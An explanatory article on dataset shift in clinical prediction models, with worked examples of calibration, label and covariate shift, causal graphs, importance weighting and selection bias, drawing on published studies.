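# Dataset shift in health AI, and prediction models built to stay stable under it

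## What a clinical prediction model learns, and what dataset shift is

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they have a certain disease now (diagnosis) or that a certain event will happen to them later (prognosis). Doctors use such models to help decide whom to test, treat, admit or monitor. PREDICT estimates five-year survival for women with early breast cancer, and QRISK estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, but very few in routine use.

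A clinical prediction model learns its formula from the records of past patients, which come from particular hospitals with their own equipment and practices. Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to develop the model and the data it is later applied to. It is one reason a model that performed well in testing can predict poorly when used in patient care.

### From patient records to a risk

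Collins and colleagues use the example of a model that estimates an injured patient's risk of dying in hospital within 28 days. Their data, from a clinical trial called CRASH-2, cover 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died. The model's inputs, X, are what is known about a patient when the prediction is due. Here they include age, sex, systolic blood pressure and the Glasgow coma score, a bedside rating of consciousness. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient dies in hospital within 28 days and 0 otherwise. The training data are the records of past patients for whom both X and Y are known.

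The example uses logistic regression, which has the form

$$\hat P(Y=1\mid X)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

Fitting the model means choosing the weights b so that the predicted probabilities match the observed deaths as closely as possible. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a far more flexible function, but it estimates the same quantity, P(Y|X), which is the share of patients with given inputs who had the outcome. Both models learn this share from the training data. If patients with low blood pressure died more often in that data, low blood pressure gets a weight that raises the predicted risk. This happens whether those patients died of shock or the hospital measured blood pressure only in people who already looked ill.

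A flexible formula can also fit chance patterns in its sample of patients, which is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues added ten inputs of random noise to a model with four real ones and refitted it on samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients. They scored each fitted model on its own training data, measuring how well it ranked patients on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Models fitted to small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for the full data.

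Internal validation checks for overfitting within the population that supplied the training data. One method is to set aside a random part of the patients as a hold-out and test the model on them. Collins and colleagues prefer methods that waste less data, such as cross-validation, which divides the data into k groups, fits the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. External validation applies the finished model, unchanged, to patients from another place or time, such as those in a trauma registry in a different country. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, describe internal validation as a test of reproducibility and overfitting, and external validation as a test of transportability and benefit. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between centres, countries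 and periods, so no study can prove a model valid everywhere.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination and calibration are separate aspects of a risk model's performance. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above patients who don't. The usual measure is the AUROC, also called the c-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains that, across all possible pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, this is the share in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk. Calibration is how closely predicted risks agree with observed frequencies. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the outcome.

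Here are five invented patients.

| Patient | Predicted risk of death | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | died |
| B | 90% | died |
| C | 85% | survived |
| D | 80% | survived |
| E | 75% | survived |

Two patients died and three survived. In all six pairings of a patient who died with one who survived, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, so the AUROC is 1. But the predicted risks add up to 4.25 expected deaths, and there were two. If the predictions were right, two or fewer deaths would occur only about 2% of the time. Halving every risk in the table lowers the expected number of deaths to about 2.1 but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC is still 1. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) notes that the curve behind the AUROC depends only on the ranks of the predictions, so it need not carry any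 information about calibration. Five patients are far too few to measure calibration. A common suggestion for a precise calibration curve is at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without.

That suggestion appears in *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), which also gives a real case where the difference mattered. A study of two million British patients compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (AUROC 0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. The extra 96 men would get treatment because of the overestimation, which AUROC does not measure.

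Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model's average predicted risk will match the overall event rate at internal validation, so comparing the two there is uninformative. In a new setting they often differ, which is why calibration matters for dataset shift. One model of obstructive coronary disease was developed at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, its predicted risks were both too high and too extreme, even though the disease was more common there (44%). *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that calibration is the performance measure that machine-learning studies most often omit.

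### Environments and dataset shift

An environment is a setting that generates data in its own way: one hospital, one period, one fleet of scanners, or some combination, such as one hospital before the covid-19 pandemic. Each environment has a joint distribution P(X,Y), which specifies how often every combination of inputs and outcome occurs. Dataset shift means that this distribution differs between development and use:

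$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)\neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X,Y)$$

Since P(X,Y) = P(X)·P(Y|X), the difference may lie in the mix of patients, in how their inputs relate to the outcome, or in both. Covariate, label and concept shift are names for some of these cases. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) lists "data set shift", "domain shift" and "distribution shift" as names for the whole problem, sometimes with small differences in meaning.

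Dataset shift is defined in terms of distributions, and a dataset is only a sample from one, so two datasets from the same hospital will differ by chance. In a simulation, Wan and colleagues trained models on 10,000 artificial patients and tested them on 1,000 further datasets from the same source. The prediction error varied between test sets even though there was no shift. A somewhat worse score at a second hospital therefore doesn't prove that the distribution has shifted. Some shifts are also harmless. Wan and colleagues count a model as failing when its P(Y|X) is wrong in the new setting, and P(X,Y) can change without making it wrong.

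A random hold-out from the training hospital can't reveal that the link between inputs and outcome differs at another hospital. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain pattern of inputs die at the training hospital, but 10% die at another. If we split the training hospital's records at random, the death rate for these patients will be about 30% in both halves. With 1,000 such patients in the hold-out, the observed share will nearly always fall between 27% and 33%; with 100,000, between 29.7% and 30.3%. More records from the training hospital make the estimate of its own rate more precise but give no information about the other hospital's. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, observe that models are nonetheless typically evaluated with this kind of random split. Collins and colleagues object to researchers who call the two halves "independent",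 since both come from one data source.

Splitting the data by environment works better. If the data come from ten hospitals, researchers can fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this with each hospital as the test set (internal-external cross-validation). This shows how much performance varies among those ten hospitals, but not how the model would perform at an eleventh that differs from them in some new way.

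### Causal graphs

Anticipating what might change at a new hospital requires an account of how the data arise, which P(Y|X) alone does not provide. The usual tool is a causal graph, in which each variable is a node. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with everything else held fixed, would change the probability of B. Leaving out the arrow means assuming that A has no direct effect on B. The arrows may not form a loop.

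Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria use a small example that is worth knowing well. A modeller wants to diagnose lung cancer from two inputs, chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Smoking causes lung cancer. It also causes heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers for that reason. Lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. The records do not include smoking. The graph therefore has four arrows:

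- smoking → lung cancer
- smoking → aspirin
- lung cancer → chest pain
- aspirin → chest pain

Variables can carry information about each other along any path in the graph, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path does so depends on its shape and on which variables the modeller conditions on. (To condition on a variable is to compare only patients with the same value of it, which is what a model does with each of its inputs.)

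In a **chain** such as smoking → lung cancer → chest pain, smokers have more chest pain. Conditioning on the middle variable, lung cancer, blocks this path. Among patients who all have lung cancer, or who all don't, knowing who smokes doesn't further help predict pain along the path.

In a **fork**, such as lung cancer ← smoking → aspirin, people on aspirin have more lung cancer although aspirin doesn't cause it. The link disappears among smokers alone and among non-smokers alone, because conditioning on the middle variable again blocks the path.

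Conditioning on a **collider**, a variable where two arrowheads meet, has the opposite effect and opens a path that was closed. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, give the example of meningitis → low blood pressure ← beta blockers (drugs that lower blood pressure). Suppose that of 100 patients, ten have meningitis and ten take beta blockers, independently of each other, so that one has both. If either is enough to lower blood pressure, 19 patients have low blood pressure. Among these 19, only one of the ten patients on beta blockers has meningitis, while all nine of the others do. Knowing whether a patient takes beta blockers therefore helps a great deal in predicting meningitis among patients with low blood pressure, because the drug can explain the low reading, although it doesn't help in the whole group.

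The general rule is called d-separation, and Wan and colleagues give it in full. A set of variables C blocks a path if there is a variable w on the path for which one of these holds:

1. the path's arrowheads do not meet at w, and w is in C;
2. the path's arrowheads meet at w, and neither w nor anything downstream of w is in C.

If C blocks every path between two variables, the graph implies that they are independent given C.

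Under this rule, two open paths join aspirin to lung cancer when the lung cancer model uses both aspirin and chest pain as inputs. One is the collider path, lung cancer → chest pain ← aspirin, which is open because chest pain is an input. It depends on how cancer and aspirin affect pain, which should be much the same in every hospital. The other is the fork through smoking, which the model can't block because smoking wasn't recorded. It depends on how readily local doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. Ordinary fitting combines the associations from both paths into one weight for aspirin. Leaving aspirin out doesn't remove the influence of local prescribing, because it opens the path chest pain ← aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer, and the weight for chest pain then partly reflects prescribing habits.

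Colliders can also create associations before anyone chooses a model's inputs, through the way patients enter the dataset. A hospital's records include only patients who were admitted, so the whole dataset is conditioned on admission. In a variant of the meningitis example, patients on beta blockers who don't have meningitis seldom appear in the data, because a local clinic looks after them. Both the drug and the disease then affect who is in the records, which creates an association between them that depends on the clinic and would vanish in a town without one.

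### Proactive and reactive methods

A modeller who knows that prescribing habits will differ in a new setting can respond in broadly two ways, which Subbaswamy and Saria distinguished in 2018. Reactive methods use data from the deployment environment to correct the model. The classic reactive method fits the model to weighted training data, giving patients large weights if their inputs are common in the new setting and small weights if they are rare. This requires inputs from the new hospital but no outcomes. Proactive methods use no deployment data. The modeller specifies which parts of the process may change and builds a predictor that does not depend on them. In the lung cancer example, the modeller need not know the next hospital's aspirin policy, only that it may differ.

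The case for proactive methods is mostly practical. A model's vendor may not know where it will run, or may sell it to hundreds of hospitals, or the relevant change may not have happened yet. But these methods protect only against the shifts that somebody thought to declare, and the protection depends on the graph being right. Butler and colleagues, who favour causal reasoning, concede that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. They also distinguish adaptive from non-adaptive solutions, which is slightly different from distinguishing proactive from reactive ones. An adaptive model keeps changing while in use, so a model that someone reweights once for a new hospital and then freezes is reactive but not adaptive.

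The reactive approach is older. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers had worked on reweighting since at least 2000, and *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gathered much of that work. In 2011 Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced a graphical notation for differences between environments. Subbaswamy and Saria, both at Johns Hopkins University, combined these two lines of work with ideas from reliability engineering. In *Tutorial*, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) complained that machine learning had no framework for reasoning about its failures, of the kind long needed for building bridges and running nuclear plants. They borrowed three tasks from that field: preventing failures, detecting them, and repairing them. They argued that work on dataset shift had been mainly reactive. Prevention would mean declaring the likely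 shifts beforehand and treating the graph as a specification that the model has to meet.

The word for a model that meets it dates from the same year. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, explain in a footnote that they call distributions "shift-stable", or just "stable", when shifts in environment leave them unchanged. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, put the term "shift-stable models" in their subtitle and state the condition exactly. For a set of environments and a set of inputs Z, the distribution P(Y|Z) is stable if, for any two environments in the set,

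$$P^{(1)}(Y\mid Z)=P^{(2)}(Y\mid Z)$$

Stability is defined relative to a set of environments. A predictor that is stable across hospitals with different aspirin policies can be unstable across hospitals that record chest pain differently, so calling a model "stable" without naming the shifts gives little information. The topic of dataset shift reached a general medical readership in July 2021, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) as a letter.

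## Covariate, label and concept shift, and changes in the patient population

There are two ways to split the joint distribution of inputs and outcome into factors:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The first product is the frequency of each kind of patient times the risk for such patients. The second is the frequency of the outcome times the frequency of particular inputs among patients with that outcome. In each basic shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays the same. The examples in this table follow Butler and colleagues.

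| Shift | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | A model developed on younger patients meets older ones |
| Concept shift | $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | A revised treatment protocol changes the risk of patients with the same inputs |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ | A disease is rarer at the second hospital but causes the same symptoms |
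| Change in $P(X\mid Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ | $P(Y)$ | Different imaging equipment shows the same disease differently |

The shift in the last row has no settled name. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses "manifestation shift" for the case where the disease itself takes a different form in the body. Label shift has several names, including prior probability shift, target shift and prevalence shift. Clinical researchers mostly write about "case mix", meaning the make-up of the patients a clinic sees. Some define a case-mix shift as covariate shift, while others use the term more loosely.

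The two products, P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y), describe the same distribution, so changing one factor in either product usually changes both factors in the other. If a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms stay the same, fewer patients have those symptoms, and those who do are less likely to have the disease. Label shift therefore changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), but it is easy to correct because the new prevalence alone determines how every patient's risk changes.

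### Label shift in numbers

A hypothetical test has 90% sensitivity (it is positive in 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it is negative in 90% of people who don't). One clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, 20% of whom have the disease, and another uses it on 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have it.

| | 20% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests among patients with the disease | 180 of 200 | 45 of 50 |
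| Positive tests among patients without it | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of positives who have the disease | 180/260 = 69% | 45/140 = 32% |
| Share of negatives who have the disease | 20/740 = 2.7% | 5/860 = 0.6% |

The test's positive predictive value is the share of patients with a positive result who have the disease. It falls by more than half from the first clinic to the second, although the test is the same. A model that learned at the first clinic that a positive result means a 69% chance of disease would overstate the risk of every patient at the second.

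The repair follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p). For a patient with inputs x,

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}$$

Label shift leaves the first ratio on the right alone. For a positive test it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 at both clinics. Only the last ratio, the odds of disease before anyone looks at x, differs. Writing the equation once for each clinic and dividing one by the other gives

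$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}}(x)=\text{odds}_{\text{old}}(x)\times\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.20/0.80}\approx 0.21\times\text{odds}_{\text{old}}(x)$$

A risk of 69% corresponds to odds of 2.25. Multiplying by 0.21 gives odds of 0.47, or a risk of 32%, as in the table. The same factor lowers the 2.7% risk after a negative test to 0.6%. This correction works for any model whose risks were right at the first clinic, however many inputs it has. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 17%, and one of 90% becomes 65%. In a logistic regression, the correction only requires subtracting 1.56 from the intercept. It doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same.

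The repair requires the new prevalence. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, note that a modeller can often estimate it precisely from few examples, because the outcome usually takes only two values. It may also be available from an epidemiological study. If neither is possible, Castro and colleagues mention a method that uses the model's known error rates. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity is positive for 14% of patients at the new clinic. If a share π of them have the disease, then 0.14 = 0.9π + 0.1(1−π), which gives π = 5% without confirming any diagnoses. With 1,000 patients, however, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 2% to 8%, and the method fails if the test's sensitivity or specificity has changed.

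Researchers often create label shift themselves. If 5% of patients have a disease, a study may recruit equal numbers with and without it, or a programmer may duplicate the rare cases in the training data. Dockès and colleagues consider this a more frequent source of label shift than real differences in prevalence. A model trained on a half-and-half sample will give a 50% risk to a patient whose risk in the clinic is 5%. The same odds correction fixes this, with a factor of 0.053.

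### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Under covariate shift, patients with the same inputs have the same risk where the model was trained and where it is used. A model with the right P(Y|X) for every kind of patient would need no correction, but few models are that accurate. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that fitting to limited data may favour a simple function that is accurate where training data are plentiful and poor where they are scarce. Suppose risk rises slowly up to the age of 60 and steeply afterwards. A straight line fitted mostly to people under 60 will follow the slow rise and underestimate the risk for older patients.

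Importance weighting is the classic reactive method mentioned earlier, and its weights are

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

If 80% of the training patients are under 60 but only 40% of the new hospital's patients are, each younger patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each older one a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. A training set of 800 younger and 200 older patients then counts as 400 and 600. A straight line fitted with these weights has to fit the older patients better, at the expense of the younger ones, who are a smaller share of the patients at the new hospital. Weighting can't make up for groups missing from the training data, such as women when the data include only men.

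Weighting also makes the estimates noisier. In this example 200 people account for most of the fit, so chance features of those 200 have more influence on it. The 1,000 weighted patients provide about as much information as 500 unweighted ones, according to a standard approximation (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). The extra noise may be acceptable if the model is a straight line that is badly wrong for old people. With enough data, a flexible model can follow the bend at 60 without weighting, which would then only add noise.

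Dockès and colleagues tested this on UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000 participants with a different age distribution. Weighting improved the linear model but worsened gradient boosting, a flexible method that adds together many small decision trees. Gradient boosting outperformed the linear model with or without the shift. Another popular remedy, which removes the part of each input that age can predict, made every model worse in every configuration because it also removed information about smoking. Based on these results, they reject the common view that simple models are safer under dataset shift. They recommend flexible models, large datasets, and a "do nothing" baseline that any correction should beat. The study covers only one outcome and one kind of shift, which the researchers produced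 by choosing whom to sample, and its training set was large.

Clinical models often have to make do with far fewer outcomes, and this is the situation Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, examined. They used a Swedish registry of 166,394 heart attack patients, of whom 351 (0.21%) had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. The model predicted this from seven inputs, including age, sex and kidney function. The authors divided the patients into a source set, standing for the old case mix, and a target set, standing for the patients the model would serve. They then compared three logistic regressions:

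- one fitted to everybody equally;
- one fitted to the target set only;
- one fitted to everybody, with weights on the source patients.

The weights came from a separate model that estimates the probability that a patient with given inputs belongs to the source set. The weight is the odds of belonging to the target set, multiplied by the ratio of the two sets' sizes and capped at 1. The cap stops a few source patients from counting several times over. The rate of cardiac arrest had also changed over the years, so the weighted model included an extra term to adjust for it.

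The main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 if the spread of the predicted risks is right and below 1 if they are too extreme, as is typical of overfitting. In one pair of scenarios, the source and target patients overlapped in age (18 to 80 in the source, 57 to 103 in the target). With 20,000 target patients, fewer than the 33,123 that a standard formula required, the weighted model had a slope of 0.98 and was better than both other models. With 73,660 target patients, the model fitted to them alone was slightly better, with a slope of 0.95 against 0.92 for the weighted model. In the other pair, the ages did not overlap, with everyone in the source over 75 and everyone in the target younger. The source patients then got weights of practically zero, so the weighted model was practically the same as the target-only model. Both had a slope of 0.77 with 20,000 target patients and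 0.94 with 67,678.

So weighting helped when the old patients resembled the new ones and there were too few new patients to train a model on alone. Even for this, the evidence is thin, since 20,000 patients would include only about 42 cardiac arrests at the overall rate. The authors estimated performance by resampling the target set 200 times and never tested the models at another hospital. They recommend always using the weights because they see no penalty, but the comparison of 0.92 with 0.95 suggests a small one.

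Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) followed up with a simulation, where the right answer is known, in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*. They ran 2,592 scenarios 200 times each and tested in each case on 100,000 new simulated patients. In the scenarios they describe in detail, a moderate covariate shift alone made almost no difference to any method. Borrowing related data raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 over the target-only model when the total sample was smallest, but by less than 0.01 when it was four times as large. When case mix, outcome rate and the effect of one input all changed together, the weighted model's slope fell to 0.81, which was still better than the target-only model's 0.73. Weights correct for differences in P(X), but in this scenario P(Y|X) also differed.

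### Predicting from causes and predicting from effects

Schölkopf and colleagues argue that whether P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) stays the same when the patient population changes depends on which variable is the cause. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of the cause's distribution, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In their example, the cell's machinery for splicing genetic transcripts may be much the same in different species, although the sequences it works on differ. A change in the patients therefore leads to covariate shift if X causes Y, because the mechanism is then P(Y|X), and to label shift if Y causes X, because the mechanism is then P(X|Y).

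Castro and colleagues suggest determining which case applies to a medical image by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a mole would not have changed a biopsy result. The cancer causes both the biopsy result and the mole's appearance, so the model predicts a cause from its effect. If the label is instead a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" based on the mole's appearance, the edit would have changed it, and the model predicts an effect from its cause. The same photographs can therefore belong to either case, depending on who or what supplied the labels.

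*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) examines how case-mix shifts affect discrimination and calibration. It defines a case-mix shift as a change in how common the causes are, with the mechanism unchanged. Calibration compares predicted risks with P(Y|X), while discrimination depends on how the predictions are distributed among patients with and without the outcome, and so on P(X|Y). A model that predicts from causes should therefore keep its calibration when the case mix changes, while its discrimination rises or falls. A model that predicts from effects should keep its discrimination, while its calibration changes. Prognosis often means predicting from causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol, and diagnosis often means predicting from effects, such as a present heart attack from chest pain.

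The two clinics above are an example of predicting from effects. Sensitivity and specificity were the same at both, but the predicted risks were wrong at the second. A hypothetical example of predicting from causes is a prognostic model that sorts patients into three risk groups and gives the correct risk for each.

| Predicted risk, which is also the true risk | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
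| 10% | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| 30% | 200 patients, 60 deaths | 800 patients, 240 deaths |
| 50% | 400 patients, 200 deaths | 100 patients, 50 deaths |
| AUROC, counting ties as half | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Both clinics have 300 deaths among 1,000 patients, and the model is perfectly calibrated at both. Its AUROC is much lower at clinic B only because most patients there have similar risks, so there is little difference to rank them by. Someone who saw only the two AUROCs might conclude that the model had failed at clinic B and refit it unnecessarily.

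*Model-Based ROC Curve* proposes a way to avoid this mistake. The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, and the predicted risks at the new clinic are enough to calculate the curve the model would have there if those risks were correct. For clinic B, the area under that calculated curve is 0.59. If the observed AUROC is also 0.59, the difference in patients explains the drop. If it is clearly lower, the model's predictions are also wrong.

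*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found a pattern similar to clinic B's when it assessed a risk model at later and later starting points in one cohort. From the earliest starting point to the latest, the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.838 in women and from 0.845 to 0.814 in men. Calibration got only slightly worse. Among men, the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points over the first four years. According to the paper, the AUROC probably fell because people at high risk had their events early and left the cohort, and the healthier people who remained were harder to tell apart.

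Van Amsterdam's theorems hold only under stated conditions. Calibration carries over exactly if the model was perfectly calibrated in the old setting, P(Y|X) is the same in both settings, and every kind of patient in the new setting also occurs in the old one. If the model was wrong about some patients, its average error will change with how common those patients are. Discrimination carries over for any model if P(X|Y) is the same in both settings and both outcomes occur in each. Neither guarantee applies if the environment also affects the mechanism, or if a hidden common cause links inputs and outcome.

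He then looked for the pattern in a published review of cardiovascular models. For each external validation he calculated the relative change in the part of the AUROC above chance:

$$\delta=\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}}-0.5}$$

If diagnostic models predict from effects, δ should vary less for them than for prognostic models. Consistent with this, the variance of δ across 1,170 validations of 342 models was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But the diagnostic group had only 16 validations of 11 models. The calculation also treats validations as independent, although prognostic models had more than three each on average. The review had no figures on calibration, so that half of the theory was not tested.

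Real models seldom fit either case neatly. Diagnostic models often include age, which is a cause of disease, not an effect. Reviews of diagnostic tests find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which the theory rules out. One reason (the "spectrum effect") is that places with more disease may also have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Van Amsterdam acknowledges both problems. Prognostic models don't always stay calibrated either. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) tested models for patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver, and found that calibration varied substantially between cohorts from different regions. The paper proposes a method that improved average calibration, apparently by dealing with concept shift. It also notes that important determinants of survival in this disease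 remain unmeasured. If two regions differ in a determinant of survival that the model doesn't include, patients with the same inputs will have different risks.

The theory still helps in interpreting a validation study. A drop in a prognostic model's AUROC is expected when the patients differ and isn't alarming by itself, but a marked change in its calibration deserves investigation. A diagnostic model that uses symptoms will probably need recalibrating at every new site. Van Amsterdam adds that if discrimination and calibration both stay the same across several hospitals, the most likely explanation is that the hospitals were too similar to test the model.

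### How patients get into a dataset

Datasets drawn from the same population can also differ, depending on who is included. In the 2017 Data Science Bowl, competitors wrote programs to predict from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. Dockès and colleagues argue that even if the winning program was accurate on held-out scans, it most likely would not have been ready for hospitals, because people had to meet many criteria to be in the dataset, including being a smoker and having had no recent medical problem such as pneumonia.

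Suppose 100 people in such a dataset have a certain kind of shadow on their scans, and 40 of them have cancer. The program learns that the shadow means a 40% risk. An ordinary hospital also scans people with pneumonia. If they add 60 people with a similar shadow and no cancer, then 40 of 160 people with the shadow have cancer, and the risk is 25%. The competition's hold-out set had no pneumonia patients either, so it could not have revealed the error. The odds correction for label shift would not fix it. Scans of people without cancer look different in the hospital, so P(X|Y) has changed along with the prevalence.

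The effect of selection on a model depends on what the selection is based on. Selection on the inputs alone produces covariate shift. For example, doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied moles contains too many suspicious ones, but the relationship between appearance and biopsy result is unchanged for the moles it contains. Selection on the outcome alone, such as recruiting a fixed number of cancer patients for a study, produces label shift. Selection on both makes entry into the dataset a collider, as in the earlier example of the clinic that looks after patients on beta blockers.

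Selection can change P(Y|X) even when it depends on a variable that is neither an input nor the outcome, which is easy to miss. Dockès and colleagues simulate a model that estimates the volume of a tumour, Y, from an image, X. The image also depends on the dose, M, of a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue show up more clearly), with X = Y + M + noise. The dose is unrelated to the size of the tumour, and the model doesn't use it. If people who got a low dose seldom enter the dataset, the people in it have mostly high values of M, so a given X tends to go with a smaller tumour than it would in general. A model fitted to them will underestimate the tumours of low-dose patients.

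External validation doesn't always reveal selection bias. If people with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will probably be missing from both the original study and the validation study, and the model will appear to perform well in both.

### One pattern in the data, several possible causes

Butler and colleagues believe that in healthcare several factors of P(X,Y) change together more often than not. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tests kidney disease models in a case where such changes are hard to separate. Chronic kidney disease was present in 62.5% of people in the small public training dataset, but in 23.7% of those in the external data, which came from American hospital records. Seven of the 24 inputs, including appetite and several urine measurements, were not routinely in those records, so the researchers gave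 every patient the typical value from the training data. Disease severity also differed. On 61 held-out patients from the training dataset the AUROC was 1.00, which suggests that the sick and the healthy there were far too easy to tell apart. On the hospital records the best model had an AUROC of 0.579, and its predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies by 68 percentage points on average.

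The paper names the change in prevalence as the most direct cause of the poor calibration, but it can't have been the only large cause. If the model was calibrated in training, its average predicted risk was 62.5% in that population. In a population that differed only in having fewer sick people, the average prediction would be the same or lower, so it would be at most 38.8 percentage points too high. Label shift also does not change the AUROC, which fell sharply here. Applying the odds correction would make the model's average predicted risks more believable, but the model would still barely be able to rank patients.

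Even when only one thing has changed, it can be hard to identify. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that performs poorly at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators try importance weighting, but it hardly helps. The hospital turns out to use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right fix is to convert the readings.

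In the earlier example, 26% of patients at the first clinic had a positive result. Suppose a new clinic reports 14%, and no outcomes are available yet. The following three explanations each fit the 14% figure exactly.

| What is different at the new clinic | Disease among positives | Disease among negatives | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease is rarer (5%), and the test works as before | 32% | 0.6% | Multiply the odds by 0.21 |
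| Disease is as common as before (20%), but a different test kit has 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity | 71% | 12% | Convert the readings if possible, or refit the model |
| The "result" is a risk factor that causes the disease, and fewer people have it | 69% | 2.7% | None |

A modeller who assumes the first explanation when the second is true will lower a risk estimate from 69% to 32% when the true risk is 71%, and will tell people with negative results that their risk is under 1% when it is 12%. The input data can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to know whether the clinic changed its test kit and whether the input is a cause or an effect of the disease.

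Outcomes from the new clinic would distinguish these three explanations, but not some others. Butler and colleagues list three ways in which P(Y|X) can appear to change: the mechanism itself has changed, a hidden common cause has become more or less frequent, or selection has distorted the relation. Suppose that in a hospital's recent records, patients with certain inputs die half as often as they used to. If a better treatment is the reason, refitting the model to those records will correct it. If the reason is that the sickest of these patients now go to another hospital, the refitted model will underestimate the risk of anyone like them who does come in. Correcting that would require the missing patients' records.

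## Changes in equipment, recording and disease definitions

The data a hospital holds on a patient depend on the patient's condition and on the equipment and rules used to record it. Castro and colleagues represent the true anatomy as an unobserved variable, Z. An image X is an imperfect measurement of Z, so the causal graph has an arrow Z → X. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), which occurs when a different scanner, resolution, contrast setting or imaging protocol produces a different image of the same anatomy. Manifestation shift is a change in P(Z|Y), the distribution of anatomy among patients with diagnosis Y. Someone who has only images and diagnoses will see a change in P(X|Y) in both cases. Imaging the same people on each scanner would show whether the scanners are responsible.

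Acquisition shift also affects data other than images. Butler and colleagues mention a model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then used on values patients report themselves, which are less accurate. They also mention the Glasgow coma score, which can differ for the same patient depending on who assigns it.

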